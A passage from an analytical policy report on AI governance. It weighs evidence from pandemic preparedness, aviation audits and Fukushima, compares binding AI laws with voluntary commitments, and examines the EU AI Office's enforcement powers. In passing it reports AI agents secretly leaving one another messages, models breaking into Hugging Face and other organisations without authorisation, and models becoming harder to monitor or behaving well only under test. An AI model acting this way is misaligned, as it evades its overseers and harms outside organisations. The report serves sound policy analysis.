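Defenders of the index argue that earlier studies made countries that counted their deaths properly look worse than countries that did not. In *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024) estimated that official figures captured about 75 per cent of COVID-19 deaths in high-income countries but only about 9 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa. Even if the true death rates had been the same, the official rate would therefore have been about eight times higher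 in high-income countries. After correcting for under-reporting and age, they found that a 10 per cent higher score was associated with a death rate about 16 per cent lower in the first 100 days.

An earlier paper, *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023), used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times. For each of 183 countries, the team divided excess deaths by the number of COVID-19 deaths it would have had if its people had died at American rates for their ages. The correlation between the index and excess deaths was 0.11 before this adjustment and −0.39 after it. The negative correlation held after a further adjustment for national income.

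But the result depended on which estimates of excess deaths the team used. It held with figures from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, an American research centre, but disappeared with those from the WHO and *The Economist*. Ledesma and colleagues point out that those two rely more heavily on officially reported deaths, which could hide a real effect. Even so, a finding that appears in only one of three datasets is fragile. Two of Ledesma's co-authors, Jessica Bell and Jennifer Nuzzo, also wrote the 2021 edition of the index.

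One category, "risk environment", did hold up in all three datasets. It covers government effectiveness, social inclusion, infrastructure and similar conditions, and has little to do with disease. It may also help explain why the United States, which had the highest overall score, had only the 41st-lowest death ratio among 57 high-income countries. The United States ranked 30th in that group for risk environment.

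National income remains the most serious confounder. Rich countries tend to score well on preparedness and may lose fewer people for other reasons, so higher scores can go with fewer deaths across all countries even if they don't predict deaths among equally wealthy ones. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 59 countries. Higher scores went with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but the link was weaker within each of two groups, advanced and emerging economies, and in most years it was not statistically significant in either. Splitting the sample also makes real effects harder to detect, so this doesn't prove that preparedness is worthless. The paper concludes that the index works better as a sign of a country's general capacity than as a forecast of deaths among similar countries.

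So the index has some predictive validity if one picks the right outcome, adjusts for age and under-reporting, and compares rich countries with poor ones. The evidence is poor that it predicts differences between similar countries, which are the ones an AI index would mostly have to compare.

### Aviation audits

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits governments. It gives each state a percentage score for how fully it has put into effect an oversight system covering legislation, licensing, airworthiness, accident investigation and other areas. By the end of 2010 ICAO had audited 93 per cent of its member states, whose airlines carried 99 per cent of the world's air traffic, according to a Flight Safety Foundation article. According to an ICAO report quoted in the article, the scores were "shown to correlate with accident rates".

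This would support the view that enforcement capacity improves safety and is worth scoring, but the evidence is weaker than for workplaces. ICAO was judging its own programme, and the quoted claim comes without a sample, a method or any adjustment for income. Wealthy countries can afford capable regulators as well as newer aircraft, better airports and more experienced pilots, and any of these could explain a correlation between audit results and accidents.

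Aviation accidents are also so rare that it is hard to judge a regulator by one country's record. The Flight Safety Foundation reports 2012 accident rates of 2.8 per million departures in Northern America, 2.7 in Asia and zero in Oceania. At the Asian rate, a country with 100,000 departures a year would expect one accident roughly every four years. It would have about a three-in-four chance of no accidents in a given year, so an accident-free year is only weak evidence that its regulator is good.

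Even a good score is weak evidence that a particular company is safe, because a careless airline can operate under a competent regulator. Likewise, ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* explains that a "significant safety concern" means that the state is not providing enough oversight, not necessarily that an airline or aircraft is unsafe.

Building such oversight takes a long time. ICAO's *USOAP Report 2022 2024*, published about 25 years after the audits began, puts the average score at 68.67 per cent. Accident investigation scored only 56.05 per cent, although aviation is well known for learning from crashes.

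### Fukushima and regulatory capture

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused a major accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The country had nuclear safety laws, two official safety bodies and a great deal of technical expertise. Parliament set up an independent inquiry, NAIIC, the first of its kind in Japan's constitutional history, to find out why these safeguards had not been enough.

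The inquiry into the Fukushima accident held 900 hours of hearings and made nine trips to nuclear plants. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*, it concluded that the relationship between the regulator, NISA, and the plant's operator, TEPCO, amounted to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. DW's *Japan's 'man-made' disaster* (2012) quotes the inquiry's report as blaming "collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO" and calling the accident's direct causes foreseeable. In a ten-year review, the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026) says the inquiry also criticised TEPCO's "manipulative management culture" and its influence over its regulators.

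This is evidence that the regulator's independence is an important part of enforcement capacity. An assessor who counted laws, agencies and engineers before 2011 could have rated Japan highly and missed how close NISA was to TEPCO. The case also fits the banking research. If strong supervisory powers help only where institutions are very good, that is probably because elsewhere the supervised companies, or politicians close to them, influence how officials use those powers.

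The Fukushima inquiry shows a plausible way that regulatory capture can lead to an accident, with detailed evidence that it happened in Japan. But the inquiry can't show how much capture raises the chance of an accident, because it covered a single case, chosen because it went wrong. Investigators had no reason to study countries where regulators were equally close to operators and no tsunami came. Hindsight may also have made the warnings look clearer than they were.

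On 20 June 2012, before the Fukushima inquiry had finished, Japan's parliament passed a law replacing both NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission with a more independent body, according to Eco-Business' *Fukushima disaster was man-made, investigation finds*. Kiyoshi Kurokawa, who chaired the inquiry, had objected that the cabinet settled its plan without waiting for the findings.

### What carries over to AI

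The evidence is strongest for the industries that least resemble frontier AI. Workplace injuries are common, their causes are well understood and they mostly harm people at the site, so researchers could run a trial with thousands of workplaces. Pandemics, banking crises and reactor accidents are more like an AI catastrophe because they are rare and can spread across borders, but the research on them consists of disputed correlations and one inquiry.

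#### Outside checks

The finding that outside inspection changes what companies do seems likely to apply to AI developers too. The California firms already had a legal duty to be safe, and inspections still made a difference. An AI developer that has promised to follow its own safety framework is in a similar position, and it has at least as much reason to cut corners when a rival is about to release a model.

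The size of the effect does not carry over to frontier AI labs. Levine suggests that inspections work because firms fix the violations found, learn from the inspector or pay more attention to safety afterwards. Learning from the inspector depends on the inspector knowing more than the firm, which is plausible for a workplace with 34 employees, the average in the California study, but much less so for a frontier lab. Nobody can spot a model that behaves well only during tests as reliably as an inspector can spot a missing machine guard. OpenAI also took weeks to realise that its own agents had been leaving one another messages, so an annual inspection might well have missed them too.

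There are only a few frontier AI developers, so a regulator doesn't need a clever method to choose which companies to visit. But it must decide which models, experiments and internal uses to examine, and Johnson and colleagues' work on targeting suggests that this choice could matter as much as the number of inspections.

#### Counting incidents

AI regulation faces almost the same under-reporting problem. A state that requires developers to report failures, and checks that they do, will record more of them than a state that doesn't, so its figures will get worse as its governance improves. This happened with American injury logs and COVID-19 deaths. Levine's team solved the problem by using records that inspections did not affect. The nearest equivalent for AI might be reports from companies whose systems a model has attacked, since those companies have their own reasons to notice.

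#### Detailed standards

ICAO's auditors can use a checklist because the industry has had decades to learn what makes flying safe. In AI, a detailed list of required tests may be out of date by the time officials finish scoring countries against it. This is a reason to give more weight to general abilities, such as noticing a new danger and acting on it quickly. The pandemic research weakly supports this. In Jang and colleagues' analysis, only two of the index's six categories, early detection and the risk environment, were significantly linked to mortality.

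Government effectiveness is better understood as something that makes specific rules work than as a substitute for them. A well-run state with no authority over frontier developers still could not stop a dangerous release. The concept is also so broad that legislators could not enact it, and rich, well-run countries would score well on it whether or not they had done anything about AI.

#### Disclosure and trust

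Disclosure helps in banking, to the extent that it does, because the readers have money at stake. Investors who see that a bank is in trouble can sell, and the fall in price puts pressure on the managers. Investors in an AI company also dislike scandals, but some may profit from the risks it takes, and most of the losses from a catastrophe would fall on people who own no shares and have no contract with the developer. Publishing a safety report is therefore less likely to discipline a developer by itself, and more depends on whether an authority reads the report and can act on it.

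The finding about public trust applies least well to prevention. Keeping a model's weights secure requires the cooperation of a few companies, not a whole population. Trust would matter more after a disaster, for instance if a government had to persuade people to accept a vaccine against an engineered pathogen. Low corruption matters both before and after a disaster, because officials who can be bought or pressured are a danger in any regulator.

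#### Capture

Regulatory capture may be a greater danger in AI than it was in Japanese nuclear power. A few companies employ much of the relevant expertise, governments want those companies to succeed for economic and military reasons, and the technology changes so quickly that officials may have to ask developers what the risks are. Competition among AI developers works against capture. So do outside researchers, who can study released models, whereas few outsiders can examine a reactor. But they can't study models that a company uses only in-house, so a regulator's independence matters most for those models.

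## Do binding rules lower the risk more than voluntary commitments?

An outside inspector needs something to hold a company to, either a legal duty or the company's own promise. The EU, South Korea and several American states have passed laws on frontier AI, while the US federal government has relied mostly on a voluntary accord that six companies signed in September 2026. The evidence on whether laws or voluntary commitments lower risk more comes from reasoning about how each works, their short record so far, and expert opinion.

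### What a law adds to a promise

A law applies to companies that would rather not comply. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models. But the code only spells out how to meet duties in the AI Act, and those duties bound Meta anyway. This matters if the least careful developers account for much of the danger, because they are also the least likely to volunteer.

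Laws can also make safety less of a competitive disadvantage. A developer that holds back a model for a month to repair its safeguards may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. If the law requires every rival to wait too, the careful developer loses little. This works only among companies that the law covers.

The usual argument for voluntary commitments is that they are faster. The European Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models in August 2026, more than five years after it proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 agreed to meet their first deadlines by the end of December. RAND's *Looking Beyond the Government’s Regulatory Toolkit* argues that companies and civil society can make up for some gaps in government action. Its evidence comes from a literature review, interviews and five tabletop exercises, which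 show what such groups might do but don't measure how much risk they remove.

Voluntary measures are also easier to revise. If models start to recognise a safety test, a company can replace the test within days, but if a statute requires that test, the legislature would have to amend the statute first. And companies may be more open with officials who can't punish them for what they reveal.

A legal duty doesn't guarantee that companies will disclose incidents either. The EU requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents, but according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software. The company also hasn't said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute thinks the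 unclear scope of the duty may be part of the reason. It recommends reading the law more broadly and giving companies stronger incentives to report voluntarily.

These advantages can cancel out. Suppose the companies that sign a voluntary code account for 60 per cent of the danger, keep 90 per cent of their promises, and have agreed to measures that remove 60 per cent of the danger where applied. The code then cuts the total risk by 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.6, or about 32 per cent. A law that covers every company, achieves 80 per cent compliance and contains weaker measures that remove 40 per cent of the danger also cuts the risk by 32 per cent. But if the signatories account for only 30 per cent of the danger, the code cuts the risk by only about 16 per cent. Which approach lowers the risk more therefore depends heavily on how dangerous the companies outside the code are, and on how much legislators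 weaken the law's measures before passing it.

### What the laws require

Most of the laws below identify frontier models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, a rough proxy for capability.

| Law | Who has duties | Main duties | In force from | Who decides how much risk is acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Providers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or that the Commission designates | Evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | August 2025; Commission enforcement from August 2026 | The developer, but the Commission can object |
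| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the heaviest duties apply above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each new model, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | January 2026 | The developer |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers, with thresholds like California's | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 | The developer |
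| South Korea's AI Basic Act, safety duties | Operators of AI systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations | Identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor for incidents, send the results to the science ministry | January 2026 | The developer, with guidance from the ministry |
| Japan's AI Promotion Act | AI businesses in general | Cooperate with government policy | 2025 | No rule on this |

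These laws leave developers to work out what counts as too dangerous. None of them sets a fixed safety standard like the limits on contaminants in drinking water. A fixed standard for AI might forbid releasing any model that gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon.

The EU comes closest to a standard. Its training-compute threshold is a tenth of the American one, and the Commission can also designate smaller models that it considers risky enough. The Act requires providers to reduce systemic risks, not just describe them. Under the Code of Practice, a developer must define in advance how much risk it will accept, and may not proceed with a model that exceeds that level. It must also normally bring in independent evaluators. The developer chooses the level, but has to justify the choice to an authority that can demand changes. A company that doesn't sign the code must show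 in another way that it complies with the Act.

California's SB 53 does not require developers to keep risk below an acceptable level. It requires a large developer to explain in a framework how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. Violating the framework is illegal, but the developer can weaken it if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of the change. The developer must also send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from in-house use of its models, and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

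The RAISE Act that New York legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after negotiating changes that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. CSIS notes that New York's law, unlike most of the frameworks CSIS compared, includes no whistleblower protections.

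South Korea's law, like the EU's, requires developers to reduce risks as well as disclose them. It doesn't specify how much they must reduce them, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

Japan chose not to include penalties for companies in its AI law. The law relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure, according to Prabhakar and colleagues, so the government can investigate a company and embarrass it. That could work well on a Japanese company that values its relationship with the state. A foreign developer with few customers in Japan has much less reason to care, and any voluntary commitment has the same weakness.

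#### Laws that copy company practice

CSIS compared six American state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's code, a set of promises companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and a proposal from Anthropic. All nine would have developers write a safety framework, publish it in some form, assess risks and reduce them. They overlap partly because governments and companies have borrowed from each other. American states enacted the bills that mirrored what leading companies were already doing, and the tougher ones failed.

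Two state AI laws lost their requirements for outside audits before becoming law. Early versions of the RAISE Act required third-party evaluation, but the requirement met fierce opposition and isn't in the signed text. California legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed it. Both laws instead require developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. Illinois kept the requirement in S.B. 315, which CSIS lists as recently approved in its analysis up to June 2026.

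A law that copies existing practice probably changes little at the companies that already follow it. It mainly extends the practice to companies that hadn't adopted it and makes it riskier for any company to abandon the practice quietly. These gains are real, but much smaller than people may expect from the phrase "binding AI safety rules".

The company safety frameworks that these laws make enforceable also have gaps. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on nine AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, found that the frameworks sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who makes decisions. At OpenAI, the leadership can overrule the internal group that advises on safety. At Google DeepMind, it was unclear which body could stop a deployment without executives' agreement. If a framework allows a company's leaders to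 override a warning, a law that requires the company to follow that framework also allows it.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's term for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Companies that train and deploy frontier models are supposed to set up four layers of control:

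1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into outside systems without anyone intending it.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
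4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord set no deadlines. The White House published some on 3 December, and Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to set minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

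The accord has no stated penalty and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the signatories and their allies disagreed about how much they had achieved. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

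As written, the accord is stricter than California's SB 53 in two ways. It calls for an external auditor, which SB 53 does not require, and its controls apply during training, when the models that attacked Hugging Face were still under internal evaluation. This supports the argument that companies will sometimes promise more than legislators can pass.

But under the accord, each company hires its own auditor and writes the internal standards that the auditor will check. The company must have an auditor a month before the standards are due. If the audit finds serious problems and the company disagrees, the accord gives no official the authority to settle the dispute. No foreign developer has signed it, and neither has Microsoft or Amazon.

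The accord did attract some companies that might not have joined a voluntary scheme on their own. xAI signed, although two months earlier the Future of Life Institute had given it a failing grade and found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. Presidential pressure may explain this. The administration had required export licences for Anthropic's best models in June, so companies had good reason to stay on good terms with it. A promise made under this kind of pressure may be more reliable than an ordinary one while the pressure lasts, but less reliable once the president loses interest.

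### How durable are promises?

In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first detailed promise by a frontier developer to pause training or hold back a model if its safeguards were inadequate for the danger. The company would wait until the safeguards were adequate, whatever its competitors were doing. In February 2026, version 3.0 of the policy removed the unilateral commitment to pause.

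Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It also said that governments had moved more slowly on AI safety than it had hoped, and that a single company could not implement some of the strictest safeguards alone. The new policy was only partly a retreat, since the Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework and a commitment to third-party audits, though the institute's reviewers wanted the company to restore the pause commitments.

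If Anthropic's argument is correct, as it may well be, the original promise gave the least protection in the situation the company wrote it for. A developer close to a dangerous capability will usually have rivals close to it too, so it has the most to lose from pausing when a pause matters most.

Other companies have faced the same pressure. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also weakened or cancelled promises to pause unilaterally, and some companies made their commitments depend on what competitors did. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. But all three positions depend on companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms that everyone can verify.

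This is good evidence that promises to pause are easily broken. But over the same period, several of these companies published longer safety frameworks and continued to let outsiders test their models. Companies seem to keep voluntary commitments that are easy to meet and drop those that could lose them the lead. The accord's demands for teams, auditors and committees are mostly easy to meet, so companies could satisfy all of them without showing whether they would withhold a profitable model if an auditor told them to.

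#### Laws can disappear too

Government rules have not always outlasted company promises. In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which, among other things, required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, less than 15 months later, whereas Anthropic's promise to pause lasted more than two years.

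The order was fragile because a president can revoke a predecessor's executive order, whereas a statute is harder to remove. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws and dropped the idea. That December, Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funds from states with "onerous" ones. CSIS reports that in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light-touch federal law that would override existing and future state rules. SB 53 is still in force.

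Legislators can weaken a statute without repealing it, as the EU did when it delayed its high-risk duties. But they had to negotiate that delay in public and vote on it, which gave opponents time to object. Anthropic could change its policy by an internal decision and announce it afterwards. An assessor can learn more from how hard a rule is to reverse than from whether lawyers would call it binding.

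### Why do experts disagree?

Two studies of expert opinion seem to conflict on mandatory measures. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) found that experts rated strict regulation among the least promising ways to prevent catastrophe. A European-oriented survey from 2024 found wide agreement that outside audits and incident reporting would be effective.

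Romanosky and colleagues surveyed 24 American experts in AI technology and policy in January and February 2025, using the Delphi method. Over three rounds, the experts considered how far each of 11 categories of legal and policy measures could give developers an incentive to reduce the risk of catastrophe. They rated most categories as uncertain in both desirability and feasibility.

The categories that did best were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. Mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors did worst. By the end, the experts had become more sceptical that most categories were feasible. They thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years.

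In the 2024 survey, 76 experts gave their views on 27 measures that could reduce systemic risks from general-purpose AI. They included specialists in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Depending on the type of risk, 62 to 87 per cent agreed that third-party audits before deployment would be effective, and 70 to 86 per cent said the same of risk assessments before deployment. More than 60 per cent also supported reporting safety incidents and sharing security information for every type of risk.

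#### Different questions

Much of the disagreement arises because the experts were judging different things. The 2024 survey asked whether practices, such as having an outsider audit a model, would work and were technically feasible. Romanosky and colleagues asked about policy instruments, such as a law that makes audits compulsory. Someone could consistently believe that audits reduce risk and that a government mandate for them is a poor idea, perhaps because there are too few qualified auditors or because the mandate would keep bad methods in use.

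The results partly overlap. The American panel's favourite category, incentives to find and disclose risks, has much the same purpose as the incident reporting that the 2024 panel supported. The experts disagreed more about whether the state should force companies to look for dangers and report them than about whether anyone should do so, and the 2024 survey barely covered compulsion.

#### Political feasibility

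Politics explains another part of the gap. The American experts answered in the weeks around Trump's inauguration, when the new administration revoked Biden's order and promised to remove barriers to AI. A mandate can't lower the risk if Congress won't pass it, so experts who considered feasibility had good reason to rate it lower. The 2024 survey asked about technical feasibility, which depends little on votes in Congress.

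A consultation of European policymakers, researchers and campaigners in mid-2024 also found a gap between the AI policies that participants wanted and those they expected. This makes it more plausible that low ratings for strict rules partly reflect pessimism about politics. But pessimism can't be the whole explanation, because most categories in the American study received low ratings for desirability as well as feasibility.

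The forecast about the federal government has held up so far, though it covered five to ten years and less than two have passed. The United States still has no comprehensive federal law on frontier AI, and compliance with a June 2026 order on testing before release is voluntary. Romanosky and colleagues concluded that progress might depend on states and voluntary measures, and California, New York and Illinois have since acted.

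#### Different panels

The panels also differed in size and make-up. The smaller one had 24 people, so a single expert changes a percentage by about four points, and small differences between categories mean little. All 24 worked in the United States, where mandatory rules face more political resistance than in Europe. The 2024 panel was larger and included people from fields outside AI, some of whom may have known more about pathogens or power grids than about how an AI regulator would work. It also considered risks such as discrimination, which have little to do with catastrophe. The leading measures had majority support for the catastrophic risks as well.

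The studies differed in all of these ways at once, so no one can calculate how much each difference contributed. The difference in questions seems the most important, since it would produce opposite-looking results even if the same people had answered both. A better study would show one group a voluntary and a mandatory version of the same measure, such as an outside audit. The group would estimate how much each version would reduce the risk if adopted and, separately, how likely each was to be adopted.

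Both studies also predate the most relevant events. The American experts rated voluntary standards highly a year before Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, and both panels answered before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Some experts might now trust voluntary commitments less, while others might doubt binding rules because the break-in happened even though California had a binding law.

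### Europe's best-known developer came last

Mistral, the leading European developer, came last of the nine companies the Future of Life Institute graded on safety in July 2026. It got an F, with a score of 0.33 on a scale where an A is worth 4. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. If binding rules make developers safer, one might expect companies based in Europe, the most heavily regulated place, to do best. The institute calls the contrast between Europe's rules and Mistral's result "European dissonance".

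Seven experts graded the companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. They thought Mistral should publish a full safety framework, improve its weak results on safety benchmarks and take extreme risks more seriously. The EU's laws had evidently not dealt with these problems by then.

But a ranking by headquarters is a poor test of EU law, which applies to any company that offers models in Europe, wherever it is based. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all do, so they have the same duties as Mistral for comparable models, and EU law covers all the companies being compared. Mistral is also the only European company in the index, so its score could reflect its managers' attitudes more than anything Europe has done.

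The index also came too early to test enforcement. It used evidence up to 3 June 2026, and the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. So when the index scored Mistral, the company had legal duties but did not yet face penalties for neglecting them.

Some of the gap may reflect openness rather than safety. Only five companies answered the institute's questionnaire, and they took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives graders more evidence to reward, and taking part is itself one of the 37 indicators. Under the EU's code, developers send their full frameworks to the Commission but have to publish summaries only where this helps to reduce risk. A European company could therefore do some of what the law requires without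 the graders seeing it.

A high grade does not show that a company is safe, either. OpenAI received the best grade for risk assessment because it ran a broad range of tests and worked with outside testers. When the institute stopped collecting evidence, OpenAI's agents had already been leaving one another messages for three weeks. The intrusion into Hugging Face followed in July.

The index contains some evidence that laws affect behaviour. As American and European deadlines approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published new or fuller safety frameworks. The institute attributes much of the rating of two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, to China's regulations rather than to their own leadership on safety. Neither company had published a full framework, and no binding Chinese rule requires one. In both cases, companies seem to have done roughly what the law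 required and not much more.

The grades fit this pattern. The best grade for safety frameworks, which several laws now require, was a B−. No company got better than a D+ for "existential safety", meaning plans to keep control of much more capable AI. The institute notes that the leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address such plans. The lower grades could also be because controlling very capable AI is harder than writing a framework. The institute keeps most of its indicators the same, so comparing later editions could show whether companies improve more in the areas the law covers than in other areas, now that the Commission can impose fines.

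## What does a regulator need to enforce its rules?

A fine for breaking a safety rule matters only if the regulator can detect and prove the violation and is willing to punish a powerful company. This requires legal powers, technical staff, access to models, money and independence. The EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, is the most useful case because it has unusually strong powers and has begun to use them.

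### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Act gives the Commission three powers. Under Article 91, it can demand the documents a developer must keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. If this is not enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. Under Article 93, it can tell the developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk revealed by an evaluation, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

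The Commission can enforce all three powers with fines. Article 101 sets the maximum at 3 per cent of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a developer that ignores a request, supplies misleading information or refuses access to a model. If obstruction carried a much smaller fine, a company that had broken a serious rule might find it cheaper to hide the evidence. The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

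The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted two weeks before the powers began, sets out the details of access. Evaluators may receive every level of access that the developer's employees have, including access to the source code and the weights. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. Otherwise, a developer could read the test questions in the logs and train the model to pass the tests.

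Before August 2026, the European Commission's access to AI models depended on companies' goodwill, and a regulator in that position learns most about the companies most willing to cooperate. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI offered access while the Commission was still pressing Anthropic for access to Claude Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities had alarmed governments. Anthropic declined a meeting about Mythos with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice, but later offered the agency access.

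Fining a developer under the new procedure takes time. The Commission must first give the developer at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings, and it has five years from the violation to impose the fine. In an emergency, it can order interim measures sooner, such as keeping a model off the market, if it finds that a developer appears to have broken the rules.

### Staff and money

About 40 people at the AI Office work on the safety of advanced models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the number at 36. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, cited a Commission official who put it at 38, with another 34 people working on regulation and compliance and 145 in the whole office. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told the European Parliament that the safety unit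 had over 40 staff. Most had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

News reports also disagreed about whether the office would get more staff. McNeil (2026) wrote in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the office was expanding by 38 people. Soares reported that the Commission had only proposed these posts, and that they depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all 38 people joined the safety and compliance teams, those two teams would have 110 people in total. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has argued that they need at least 200. The think tank Pour Demain, in a report cited by Lawfare, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

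Money affects who will take these jobs. In 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* compared the office's €46.5 million with the £100 million that Britain's AI Security Institute started with. At least two people had left the AI Office for the institute that year. Losing two specialists could remove most of a small unit's expertise in a subject such as biological weapons, though it would hardly matter to a large inspectorate.

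The office's workload is growing too. Lawfare notes that the AI Omnibus makes the office responsible for AI systems built by the developer of the underlying model, and for AI within very large online platforms. Many of these systems have little to do with catastrophe, so the office could gain staff and still give less attention to frontier models.

### The first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of the most advanced models received additional questions about their duties to manage systemic risk. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

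Virkkunen told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission had asked developers how they prevent people, or AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor models after release. She did not name the companies. More than 30 firms received questions about copyright, so counting requests would overstate the attention paid to catastrophic risk.

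If a company doesn't answer a request from the European Commission, the Commission can send a second one, and the company risks a fine only after that, Euractiv explains. The Commission calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and says it may use its formal powers if the dialogues fall short.

In October, Virkkunen discussed the requests at a summit in Dublin. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, links them to two incidents from the summer: OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations. The two companies had volunteered documents, but the office judged them insufficient. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission asked both companies for more information in November, including how many incidents had occurred,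 where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents. A New York Times investigation, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), called the Hugging Face intrusion a murky area for enforcement because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. But the Commission says developers must notify it once they know they are building one of the most advanced models, which suggests that some duties begin before release. OpenAI or Anthropic could take the question to court if the Commission tried to punish them. Employee-level access to a model is of little use to the office if a court later rules that it had no right to request that access.

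The Commission has spoken more firmly than it has acted. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for developers to get their house in order and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Voss complained that enforcement was weaker than he would like. In November campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament published an open letter to the European Council, which is made up of the member states' leaders. The letter called for full enforcement, in which the Commission would follow its requests for information with evaluations, removal from the market and fines.

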